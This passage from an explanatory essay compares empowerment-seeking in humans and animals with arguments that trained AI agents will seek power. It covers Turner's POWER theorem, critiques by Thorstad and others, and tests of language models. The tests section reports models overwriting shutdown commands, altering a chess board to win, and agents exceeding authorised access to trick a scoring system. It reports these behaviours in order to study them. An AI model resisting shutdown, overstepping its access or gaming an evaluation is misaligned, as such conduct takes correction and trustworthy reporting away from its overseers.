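Empowerment is 1 bit without swaps, 0.39 bits with 15% swaps and 0.12 bits with 30%. Without swaps, people picked the free side on 69% of trials, 19 points above an even split. If this preference had shrunk in proportion to empowerment, it would have fallen by about 12 points with 15% swaps and 17 points with 30%. It fell by only 2.4 and 5.4 points, and neither the trend nor its direction was statistically certain.

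A defender of empowerment could reply that 0.12 bits is still more than the forced side offers, where only one key works and the person has no control over the picture. (If waiting counts as an action, both sides gain some empowerment, but the free side still has more.) An agent that always took the side with more empowerment would pick the free side every time unless swaps reached 50%. But people's choices were not all-or-nothing. In the second experiment, the same 36 people picked the free side 19 percentage points less often when the forced picture's chance of reward rose by 0.10. Since they were sensitive to the size of a difference in reward, it is odd that they responded so weakly to the size of a difference in control.

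The experiment was too small to settle the matter. The estimated trend is a fall, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a rise about as steep as that fall to a fall almost three times as steep. With the steepest fall in the interval, the drop at 30% swaps would be about 15 points, close to the drop expected under proportionality.

The calculation also assumes that people care about the final picture. When they pressed a key, a light red marker appeared above the picture they had picked. If there was a swap, the marker jumped to the other picture after a quarter of a second. The table shows how empowerment on the free side depends on which of these events counts as the outcome.

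| Outcome | No swaps | 15% swaps | 30% swaps | Predicted preference for the free side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a reward comes | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | None |
| The final picture | 1 bit | 0.39 bits | 0.12 bits | Falls steeply |
| Where the marker first appears | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Stays the same |

The marker fits the results best. It is also the most immediate effect of the key press, and other experiments have found that immediate effects are motivating. But a theory that allows any of these outcomes has not predicted the result. An experimenter could test the marker explanation by removing the marker and seeing whether swaps then discourage people.

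The first experiment is further evidence that people were not seeking control over the reward. Choosing between the two free pictures gave people no control over the reward when both paid half the time, 0.19 bits when one paid with probability 0.75 and the other with 0.25, and 1 bit when one always paid and the other never did. Yet people picked the free side at almost the same rate in all three blocks, where their control over the pictures stayed at 1 bit.

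### What a pigeon can tell apart

The pigeons in *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons* had four keys on each side. Three keys gave food on the free side, and one did on the forced side. If each second stage amounts to a single peck, empowerment depends on what the bird can tell apart.

| What the bird distinguishes | Free side | Forced side |
|---|---|---|
| Food from no food | 1 bit | 1 bit |
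| Which of the four keys it pecked | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Which key gave food, with all failures alike | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Which key failed, with all food alike | 1 bit | 2 bits |

The first two descriptions are the most natural, but only the third predicts the pigeons' consistent preference for the free side. A hungry bird might well see the world that way, but the third description makes finer distinctions among good outcomes than among bad ones. The choice of states therefore reflects the value of food, which the formula itself leaves out.

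People seem to choose how finely to describe the world according to their goals. In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) asked 70 people to discover how flasks in a virtual laboratory affected one another. At each step, people chose which property of a flask to change and whether to observe the results in coarse, medium or fine detail. Finer observations were noisier. People chose medium detail most often, on 43% of decisions, and those who used it more tended to achieve more of their goals.

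Ordinary empowerment best predicted which properties people changed. Their choice of detail fitted better with what Dai and colleagues call representational empowerment, which measures how many different models of the world a person could reach by revising their current one. In practice, the researchers compared models by which goals each one allowed people to achieve, so they had to specify the goals before they could say which distinctions were worth making.

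### More options, worse options and familiar options

The evidence fits the prediction about unused options. In the block where one free picture always paid and the other never did, most people took only the paying one, yet they still preferred the free side. Pigeons likewise preferred a side with a slow yellow key that they almost never pecked. A measure of what an individual could do fits both results better than a measure of the variety it actually experiences.

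The evidence on the number of options is weaker. Adding a third working key to two should raise empowerment from 1 bit to 1.58 bits if the bird cares which key it uses, but extra keys did not reliably strengthen the pigeons' preference. In a brain-imaging study, however, some people paid more for larger sets of items, and the better chance of a good item could not fully explain the difference.

People give up choice for a large enough reward, which is compatible with a drive for empowerment that competes with other wants. But the appeal of choosing itself also depends on what the options are, which is harder for empowerment to explain. In a session with both gains and losses, people liked the choice cue more than the no-choice cue only when they could gain, although they had the same number of options either way. Pigeons avoided a choice that included a small, tempting reward. Temptation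 and fear of regret may hide a constant bonus for choice, but the theory then needs extra terms for the cases that contradict it.

Evidence on whether the preference fades with familiarity is mixed. People's preference for the free side did not fade during the sessions, but the sessions were short. Hens tested over months showed a weaker preference later on, though changes in the procedure may have caused this. The five-month-olds watched another infant's legs instead of their own, which also seems to fit White's account, in which interest needs new possibilities, better than a drive that never fades.

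### Little Alchemy

Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) also looked for empowerment directly in how people explore. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, they analysed how 29,493 people played Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and try to make new elements by combining two at a time. Fire and earth make lava, for example. Players keep every element they make, and there are 720 to find, but only about one in 75 possible combinations works. The game offers no outside reward.

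The researchers scored each element by how many others it can help make. "Human" leads to 83 elements and "alien" to only one. This score roughly approximates empowerment, because it includes combinations with elements the player may not yet have. Players do not know the game's rules in advance, so the researchers used neural networks to estimate which combinations would seem promising.

Players favoured combinations likely to produce elements with many uses. In the statistical model, this tendency had a coefficient of 0.38, compared with 0.22 for the tendency to try elements they had rarely used. Creating an element with many uses also made players more likely to continue, whereas recent success in itself made them slightly more likely to stop.

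Some of this preference is an attempt to find combinations that work, since a failed combination creates no new options. When Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with other combinations that would have succeeded, and failures only with other failures, the coefficient for empowerment was 0.08. This analysis used the game's true rules instead of the estimates, so the coefficient is not strictly comparable with 0.38, but it suggests that future options have only a modest attraction of their own.

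The researchers then ran two smaller versions of the game with the same underlying rules. In one, 97 people saw ordinary pictures and names, and in the other, 98 people saw scrambled pictures with meaningless names. The coefficient for empowerment was 0.30 with the ordinary pictures and names and −0.05 with the scrambled and meaningless ones. The difference shows that people rely on what they know about the world to guess which elements will be useful. It does not count against a drive for empowerment, because people cannot seek empowerment if they don't know where to find it.

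Players of Little Alchemy may want options only for what those options will bring. The goal of the game is to collect elements, and a computer program that chose by empowerment, using the game's true rules, built larger collections than people did. Someone who cared only about the size of their collection would therefore also prefer "human" to "alien". In the two smaller versions, the experimenters also paid people for making new elements.

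An experimenter could separate the two motives by letting players choose between "human" and "alien", and adding enough ready-made elements to "alien" to match everything that "human" would lead to. If the ready-made elements could not be combined with anything, a player who only wanted a large collection would take them and save the work. Choosing "human" anyway would suggest that a player likes the options themselves, or at least likes using them.

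### Crafter

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), Lidayan, Du and colleagues let adults and children play the survival game Crafter for up to 20 minutes, with no stated goal or visible score. They compared three measures of each person's play: entropy (the variety of states the player visited), information gain (how new the player's actions were in each state), and empowerment (how reliably different actions had different effects).

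People with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more achievements, but information gain showed no such relationship. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may guide exploration early on and control may guide it later.

The researchers estimated empowerment from the effects a player had already seen and added it up over all states, so the total tends to grow whenever someone tries more things. Its steady rise therefore does not show that a desire for control never fades. Each state also included the player's inventory. Many achievements in Crafter consist of collecting or making something, so a player who unlocked more of them would usually visit more states and accumulate more empowerment.

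The artificial agents in the study are another reason for caution. One group was rewarded for a form of information gain and another for progress in the game. Neither was rewarded for empowerment, but both ended up with more of it than the children, after far more practice. People could also gain a lot of control while pursuing something else.

### Learning what causes what

In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) argue that seeking empowerment and learning about causes naturally go together. To find out whether one thing causes another, a person changes the first and sees whether the second changes. Someone who looks for actions with varied and predictable effects will therefore discover causes, and understanding those causes will give them more control.

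In one experiment, children aged five to ten and adults encountered three virtual machines. One was controllable but produced no variety, one produced variety that people could not control, and one offered both control and variety. Most people preferred the third machine when they had to carry out new tasks. This shows that even children recognise that control is useful, but the tasks gave them a practical reason to want it.

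In *Understand Intrinsic Motivation in Causal Learning Through Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Dai and Gopnik ran two experiments, each with about 40 adults, to compare the same three measures as the Crafter study. In one, people combined objects in a virtual pot to discover a hidden rule. In the other, they built objects to find out which features activated a detector. The table shows, for each measure, how the odds of choosing an action changed when the action's score was one standard deviation higher.

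| Measure | Virtual pot | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | +49% | +56% |
| Information gain | +12% | +36% |
| Entropy | +10% | −13% |

In the experiment with the pot, empowerment was the only one of the three measures that predicted how well people later answered questions about the rule. This evidence is weak, because the three measures together did not significantly improve the prediction. In the experiment with the detector, both empowerment and information gain predicted whether people identified the right features.

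The results for information gain may differ because of how the researchers measured it. In Crafter and in the experiment with the pot, they counted how often people had tried an action, which is closer to measuring novelty. For the detector, they calculated how much each test would reduce a person's uncertainty about the rule, and information gain did much better. Part of empowerment's apparent advantage over curiosity may therefore come from measuring curiosity crudely.

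Dai and Gopnik also told people to find the rule and offered them a bonus. Someone who wants to find a rule has good reason to choose actions with clear and reliable effects, even if they don't value control in itself. Alison Gopnik co-wrote the Crafter study and all the causal-learning studies described here, so replications by other groups would be particularly useful.

### A rival measure

Mistry and Liljeholm proposed instrumental divergence without relying on empowerment, and the two measures agree in their imaginary casino. The measures differ when some actions are duplicates. Suppose a room has two slot machines, one that always gives a blue token and one that always gives a green token. Both measures equal 1 bit. If the casino adds eight more green machines, empowerment stays at 1 bit because the player can still get either colour at will. Divergence weights all ten machines equally,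 so it falls to 0.47 bits. People who want empowerment should not mind the extra machines, while people whose preference follows divergence should like the room less.

Divergence does not explain the pigeons' preference any better. Measured over food and no food, it is 0.81 bits on both sides.

The measures also differ in whether it matters who makes the choice. Divergence compares the results of the available machines, whoever operates them. Empowerment depends on the individual's own actions, so it falls to zero when a computer plays. The casino experiments, with 24 students in each, support requiring that the individual be the one who acts. Students preferred a room with two different machines to a room with identical ones when both rooms had the same average payoff. In the second experiment, they showed no preference for the room with different machines when the computer would play there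 and they could play for themselves in the other room. Playing for themselves also appealed to them more when the machines differed.

These students cared whether their choices made a difference, but the people whose pictures the computer swapped hardly seemed to. Money could explain the difference. Control over colour might become useful in the casino because the tokens' values changed, whereas the swapped pictures always paid equally often. Mistry and Liljeholm accept that the preference might weaken or disappear if the tokens' values stayed fixed.

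Munuera and colleagues state that instrumental divergence was equal on the free and forced sides of their third experiment because all the pictures led to reward equally often. This treats the reward as the outcome. Mistry and Liljeholm instead define divergence over what the player sees, such as the colour of a token, to keep it separate from money. By their definition, the free side had more divergence, at least when there were no swaps, because each key led to a different picture.

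*Substance use and the value of control* (Giovanni and Liljeholm, 2026) used a later version of the casino that separated control from free choice more fully. It tested 133 adults who had used drugs or alcohol. They chose a room before learning what each colour was worth, and could earn up to $15 in real money. Participants who had abstained for at least three months preferred rooms where they could choose between machines with different results, but those who had used a substance within the past month did not.

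Once in a room that offered control, the two groups did not differ significantly in how close they came to the best possible earnings. People can therefore use control equally well without being equally attracted to it. The study can't establish that drug use caused the difference in attraction. The attraction may also have been instrumental. Giovanni and Liljeholm told people to earn as much as they could and warned them that the colours' values would change unpredictably, so choosing a room with control was sensible. The experimenters had arranged the values so that these rooms did not pay more on average, but participants couldn't know that beforehand.

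### Where the analogy holds

Empowerment predicts which situations people and animals find attractive better than it predicts how attractive they find them. It correctly implies that an unused option can matter, and that variety controlled by someone else is not a substitute for choosing. But preferences do not reliably rise and fall with empowerment as measured in bits, and the appeal of choosing also depends on how good the options are. The results would fit better with a response to a rough sense of having worthwhile options than with a drive to maximise empowerment. That response could come from evolution, learning or an expectation that control will bring rewards.

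A fairer test of the drive would specify the outcomes in advance and give them all the same permanent value. The experimenter could then vary how many outcomes people can reach, and how reliably, while keeping the effort and number of keys constant. If people paid more for each additional bit of empowerment, knowing it could never earn them anything, empowerment would explain something that expected usefulness does not.

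## From seeking options to seeking power

Some researchers worry that advanced artificial agents will seek power, which means acting to gain or keep the ability to achieve many different goals, including by acquiring resources or influence over people. An agent might seek power because control helps it get something else it wants, just as money is useful to people with very different plans. It might also do so because its designer rewards control directly, for example with an empowerment bonus.

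Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed that intelligent agents would tend to seek power as a means to other goals. According to Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these would help them achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) explains that the argument rests on the usefulness of power and doesn't assume that machines share people's appetite for it. The experiments on choice in people and animals therefore aren't evidence for or against the argument. They are more relevant to whether an agent could come to want control for its own sake.

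### POWER and its theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) mathematically formalized the idea of control as a means to other goals in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They considered all the ways of assigning rewards to the states of an environment and asked which actions would be best under most of them.

Suppose an agent can take one of two paths. The left path leads to a room it can never leave, and the right path leads to a hall with three doors, each opening onto another such room. The agent is patient, so only the reward in its final room matters. The four rooms' rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each room is equally likely to be the best, and three of the four are beyond the hall, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4. On average, the left room's reward is 1/2 and the best reward beyond the hall is 3/4.

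Turner and colleagues call their measure of control POWER:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the total reward an agent would collect from state s onwards if it acted optimally, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer influence. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The average is taken over a chosen distribution of possible rewards. In a room that gives a reward of r at every step forever, V\*(s) − R(s) is rγ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor in front gives r. The left room therefore has a POWER of 1/2 and the hall 3/4.

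The hall's POWER happens to equal the probability that going right is optimal. If rewards ran from 0 to 10, the POWER would be 7.5, but the probability would still be 3/4.

The theorem doesn't require the rewards to be random. Suppose the left room gives a reward of 10 and the others give 6, 3 and 1, so going left is best. There are 24 ways to assign these four rewards to the four rooms. The left room gets the 10 in six of them, and going right is best in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for patient agents. Suppose two moves lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, and one set contains a copy of the other. For any set of rewards, the move to the larger set of outcomes is then optimal under at least as many rearrangements of those rewards as the move to the smaller set.

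If the left room represents shutdown and the other three represent things the agent could go on doing, staying on is the better choice under most rearrangements. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents would tend to avoid shutdown. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

A move that leads to more POWER isn't always better. Suppose the road north leads to a café, where a traveller can stay for good or walk on to a hall with two rooms, while the road east leads straight to the hall. With rewards between 0 and 1 as before, the café has a POWER of 3/4, because three endings are possible from there, and the hall has a POWER of 2/3. But going north is optimal only if the café is the best ending, which has a probability of 1/3. Otherwise, the traveller reaches the best room sooner by going east. Turner and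 colleagues give an example with these figures to show that their theorem is not true by definition.

### Where POWER and empowerment part

The two measures agree at the fork. Empowerment over one step is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits in the hall and zero in the left room.

Empowerment and POWER can disagree because POWER depends on which reward functions are possible. The rat that could choose which foot got a shock had 1 bit of empowerment, but if every possible reward function makes the two shocks equally bad, the choice adds nothing to its POWER.

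Empowerment and POWER also differ in how they account for time. Suppose one traveller can choose between two places for lunch and, separately, between two hotels. Another must buy one of two packages, each with a fixed lunch and hotel. Both travellers have 1 bit of empowerment over where they are at noon and 1 bit over where they are at night. The first has more POWER, because someone who likes the lunch in one package and the hotel in the other can have both. Turner and colleagues make this point with a more abstract example and accept that a measure of empowerment over whole paths might avoid the problem.

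Neither measure, in its basic form, accounts for what the agent knows. Some combination of numbers will win the lottery, so an optimal player has the POWER to win it. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows.

The difference between using control and keeping it matters more for predicting behaviour. An agent that enters the hall to reach a good room will go through one of the doors and lose access to the other two. An agent rewarded only for empowerment would stay in the hall as long as it could. Researchers could therefore check whether an agent gives up its options once it has found what it wants.

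### From optimal agents to trained ones

The theorem concerns imaginary agents that act optimally. An argument that real, trained agents will seek power usually runs like this:

- Having options helps with most goals.
- Training produces agents that pursue goals.
- A preference for options that an agent learns in training extends to new situations.
- In those situations, it includes influence over people and resistance to shutdown.

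### Do options help with most goals?

The answer depends on how one counts outcomes. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. An agent can move between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland has six states and there are three rooms beyond the hall, the best of the nine states is in Dreamland with probability 2/3. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents should choose to enter Dreamland.

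Thorstad sees a dilemma. If agents really would choose Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would see that all the dreams are much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, which also weakens the original argument about shutdown.

A defender can reply that the differences that matter are those relevant to an agent's goals, and that most useful goals concern the world outside the machine, where staying switched on makes more outcomes possible. That seems right, but it is a claim about the goals agents will have, and it doesn't follow from the theorem. Empowerment similarly predicted the pigeons' preference only under one description of the keys.

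Using decision theory, Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* (unrelated to Mistry and Liljeholm's measure of the same name) that even an agent with randomly selected desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, and towards preserving its present desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the second bias, arguing that rationality about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

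### What kind of agents does training produce?

Trained agents are rarely optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that a similar result holds for non-optimal agents if their decision-making is retargetable. This means that changing an agent's settings, such as the reward for each outcome, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

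Turner and Tadepalli use a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man with three endings, in which the player meets a deadly ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. There are six ways to assign values of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. The ghost gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in four, so most assignments lead the player to stay alive. A player that ignores the values and always runs into the ghost is not retargetable, and the result doesn't apply to it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful. If so, the flexibility that lets developers train agents for many tasks would also make power-seeking more common among the possible outcomes of training.

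However, developers don't pick settings at random. Thorstad objects that counting rearranged values is little help in predicting how a particular agent will behave. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. The opposite values are just as easy to write down, but that doesn't mean he could easily have had them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but reply that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to specify. This disagreement is about how well training works, so counting can't settle it.

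Thorstad notes that many of these arguments assume that agents have goals and optimise them, which may not describe real systems well.

### Does the preference extend to new situations?

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) takes some account of training by counting only the goals that fit how an agent behaved during training. Several goals can fit that behavior equally well. In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

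Suppose a trained agent enters a new situation where it can shut down or keep running. Training has not fixed the rewards of states it never visited, so every rearrangement of those rewards fits its training equally well. If shutting down is best under one goal, swapping the reward for shutdown with that of a state the agent can keep returning to creates a goal under which it avoids shutdown, because it can now collect the high reward repeatedly instead of once. With n such states, each goal that leads to shutdown has n counterparts that lead the agent to avoid it. Ignoring ties, the agent therefore avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals, which is 75% with three such states and 99% with 99.

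Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this result. The agent learns a goal drawn at random from those that fit its training. No reward is negative, and the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. It also can't return from the new situation to any state it visited in training. Some of these assumptions exclude ordinary cases, such as an agent that loses a point for every hour of work and so might prefer to be switched off.

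The most doubtful assumption is that goals are selected at random. A person who has learned not to rob old ladies doesn't have a random attitude to robbing old men. Similarly, what an agent learns about familiar states may shape how it values new ones, even though its past rewards are logically compatible with any values for the new ones.

Experiments show that agents can carry the wrong goal into new settings. Thorstad describes an agent trained to open chests with keys. In an environment full of keys, it ignored the chests and kept collecting keys when it had more than it needed, even though keys had been useful only for opening chests. This is a small example of how an agent could come to seek a means regardless of its use.

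Thorstad doubts that such mistakes will lead to a catastrophe, because agents trained in a wider range of environments should make fewer of them. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused on moral grounds, which shows that it could identify the right answer but not that it would act on it.

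*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to distrust good behaviour in training. An agent with harmful goals might behave well for as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise anything else, and the rewards it earned would strengthen those goals. But since good behaviour can't count as evidence against this theory, the theory needs support from other evidence, such as how agents act when they believe nobody is watching.

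### Does it include power over people?

An agent could like having options without wanting to control anyone. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would help agents reach their goals, the claim that they would pursue it, and the much stronger claim that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that more money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without destroying all their rivals.

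According to Thorstad, Gallow adds that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer others to interact with. Whether it did would depend on the agent's goal, since a world without opponents offers more to an agent that wants to build things undisturbed than to one that wants to play chess against people.

Thorstad argues that an agent's resistance to shutdown would explain why people might fail to stop it if it were trying to disempower them, but doesn't show that it would try. This is a fair criticism of the inference from the theorem to catastrophe. But an agent that disables its off switch has already taken some control away from people, even if its goal is harmless.

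*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that instrumental convergence contains some truth but argues that it may not tell us much about how future agents will behave. Predictions based on it should be more reliable if agents have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. The fork suggests one reason, since a quarter of equally likely goals favour going left when there are three rooms beyond the hall, but only one in a thousand does when there are 999.

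### Tests with language models

Researchers have also looked for power-seeking in large language models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which models were told to shut themselves down partway through a series of maths problems. Some overwrote the shutdown command, sometimes even after being explicitly told not to. Palisade, a research group, ran this kind of test on models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that resistance to shutdown differed considerably between developers and was highest in xAI's Grok 4.

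These results fit instrumental convergence, since a model that shuts down can't finish its problems. The differences between developers suggest that an unfinished task isn't enough to produce resistance and that how a model was trained also matters. It may also have been unclear which instruction took priority. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), which presents another test of such behaviour, cites a 2025 analysis by Rajamanoharan and Nanda of whether the cause was self-preservation or ambiguity.

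Neither explanation requires a desire to keep running for its own sake. An experimenter could test for such a desire by letting the model finish every problem before announcing the shutdown. A model that had resisted only to complete its work would then have no reason to resist.

In a different experiment, models played chess against Stockfish, a very strong program. The models occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially when told that they couldn't win by normal play. Altering the board looks like a means to winning, and it doesn't suggest that they valued control over the board for any other reason.

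*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tests versions of OLMo-3 saved at different stages of training. Comparing them can show whether reinforcement learning makes power-seeking more common. The models respond to written scenarios, some of which present the task as serving a social good, such as organising a conference on climate change. Another language model scores each answer for behaviours including self-preservation, acquiring resources, deception and avoiding shutdown, on a scale from 0 (no sign of the behaviour) to 1 (a clear case).

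The scoring model's instructions define these behaviours as unrequested steps towards an assigned goal. A high score would therefore be evidence that a model seeks power as a means to that goal. The test isn't designed to detect a desire for power for its own sake. It also measures what models write about a situation, which may differ from what they would do in it.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), METR and Redwood Research found that agents which exceeded their authorised access during an evaluation put days of work into tricking its scoring system. This suggests that access was a means to a better score rather than an end in itself.

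### Rewarding an agent for a human's empowerment

Some researchers propose rewarding an agent for a human's empowerment instead of its own. An assistant could then help people without working out what they want, because greater empowerment would make them better able to get it, whatever it is. Turner and colleagues cite game experiments in which agents that maximised a human player's empowerment were helpful and agents that minimised it acted as adversaries.

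An assistant that maximised its user's empowerment would have some reason to let the user switch it off. Suppose it can bring about any of eight outcomes at the user's request, and being switched off is a ninth. The user has log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits of empowerment with a working switch and 3 bits without one. But if disabling the switch allowed the assistant to offer ten outcomes, the user would have 3.32 bits, so the assistant would have more reason to disable it. The user might also want fewer options. People sometimes pay to avoid a decision, but an assistant that only maximised their empowerment would keep leaving the decision to them.

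Helping one person can also reduce what others can do. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this on 400 randomly generated layouts of a five-by-five grid. A simulated user and bystander walked towards goals that reappeared elsewhere once reached, while an assistant moved boxes that could block their way. In one version, the researchers rewarded the assistant for the user's effective empowerment over three steps. In another, the assistant inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it.

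Yang and colleagues then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table shows how often the trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment. Each row covers 100 layouts.

| What the assistant could do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Helped with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
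| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed the bystander without being rewarded for it. One that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there and freeing the bystander brought no reward.

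The large difference in the last row may come from how the two assistants handled the bystander's movements. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant pursuing an inferred goal treated them as interference and froze the bystander to prevent it. The other assistant had less reason to intervene because its calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander moved at random. The effect of a new ability therefore depended on the assistant's goal, and more capable assistants were not always more harmful.

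The paper counts any reduction, however small, as disempowerment. Unless the researchers excluded reductions that chance could explain, an assistant that helped the bystander as often as it hindered would score about 50%, close to several of the figures in the table. The 96% figure is much too high to explain this way. The simulated bystanders also followed fixed rules, whereas real people might learn to work around an assistant or complain about it.

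In a preliminary experiment, Yang and colleagues rewarded the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this reward in 106 layouts where an assistant working only for the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment increased in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but users reached their goals less often. The researchers weighted the two people equally, and they acknowledge that there is no established way to decide whose empowerment should count for more. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them could do.

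## What evolved control drives suggest about trained agents

Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants, and along the way it may have produced animals that want control. Training might do something similar to artificial agents, even if no developer intends it. The argument has four steps:

- Natural selection produced animals that want control.
- It did so because control helps with many of the tasks an animal faces, such as finding food and escaping danger.
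- Training also favours success at many tasks, and control helps with those too.
- Trained agents will therefore tend to want control.

The comparison with animals adds to the argument from instrumental convergence only if trained agents come to want control for its own sake. An agent with a drive like an animal's might keep control after finishing its task, when an agent that sought control only as a means would have no reason to.

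The claim about animals is uncertain because their preferences for choice are mostly small, and nobody knows whether these preferences are inherited. If each pigeon learns from experience that having a choice tends to bring better food, only the ability to learn evolved. The argument would then fail as stated, but the pigeons might be more relevant to AI, because an animal that learns from rewards resembles an agent in training more than an evolving species does.

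### Elephants and coffee

In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Intelligence, like horns, helps an animal pursue its goals but doesn't supply them. Animals have a survival instinct because they evolved, and AI systems did not have to evolve one.

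Zador and LeCun use elephants as an example. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance. The two sexes are presumably about equally intelligent, so intelligence can't explain the difference. But Zador and LeCun also say that males fight because only the strongest get to mate. Male elephants seek dominance when it benefits them, so the example doesn't rule out that a machine would do the same.

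The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that a machine can resist being switched off without having an instinct to do so. His example, in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, is a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose the reward is 1, and there is a 1% chance that a person will switch the robot off before it fetches the coffee. If the robot can disable that person without losing any reward, doing so raises its expected reward from 0.99 to 1.

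Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate. In this example, a risk of more than 1% of losing the coffee would deter the robot. LeCun added that sensible designers would build in safeguards, and here a penalty of just over 0.01 would be enough. Russell doubted that designers can be relied on to get objectives right. He took LeCun's remark that Facebook no longer maximised clicks as proof that the company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective.

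LeCun also pointed out that Russell's coffee-fetching robot would lose its interest in self-preservation once it had delivered the coffee. That is true of the robot, but people still object to being locked in a room after they have got what they wanted. Russell's argument rests on the usefulness of staying switched on, so it doesn't need evidence from animals. The comparison with animals matters for whether a robot would still seek control after finishing its task.

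LeCun also argues that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in drives, because otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate one another. But an animal that lives alone gains little from dominating others, so it would have little instrumental reason to try even if instrumental goals were generally strong.

The premise that AI doesn't evolve may not stay true. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) reports that Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry think AI systems capable of evolving could become dangerous well before they reach human-level intelligence. If programs copied themselves with small variations, those hardest to delete would leave the most copies, whatever their designers wanted. If developers instead chose which versions to copy, the process would be more like breeding cattle and could favour docile programs.

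### What evolution shapes and what training shapes

The AI researcher Quintin Pope has criticised comparisons between evolution and training in several essays. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), he points out that natural selection affects an animal's values only indirectly. It changes genes, which influence how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding, and the brain then learns from experience what to want. Training, by contrast, directly adjusts the network that produces an agent's behaviour. Pope therefore thinks how a person learns values over a lifetime is a better guide to AI than how the species evolved.

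Steven Byrnes, who works on neuroscience and AI safety, also prefers this comparison. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he likens the human genome to the code a programmer writes, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training run. Innate drives then correspond to the agent's reward function. An evolved desire for control would correspond to something like an empowerment bonus, which an agent has only if somebody programs it in. By this comparison, the animal evidence gives no reason to expect an agent without such a bonus to have a built-in desire for control, although it might still learn one.

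Pope explains how learning could produce such a desire, though control isn't his subject. Natural selection could not have made early humans want to spread their genes as such, because none of them had the concept of genetic fitness. In his view, people come to value things they have found rewarding and can easily form a concept of. Control often meets both conditions. A child can notice that a door opened because she pushed it, and an agent can represent that it has access to a file. If access has regularly led to reward, the agent might come to value access itself.

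How likely this is depends on what training rewards. Kaj Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) that, if the analogy with evolution holds, AI systems should mostly do what their training selected them to do. A system trained to answer questions would then tend to answer questions. A system would learn to value control only if gaining control had helped it get rewards during training. This is more plausible for an agent that runs a computer network than for one that translates recipes.

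### How often feedback arrives

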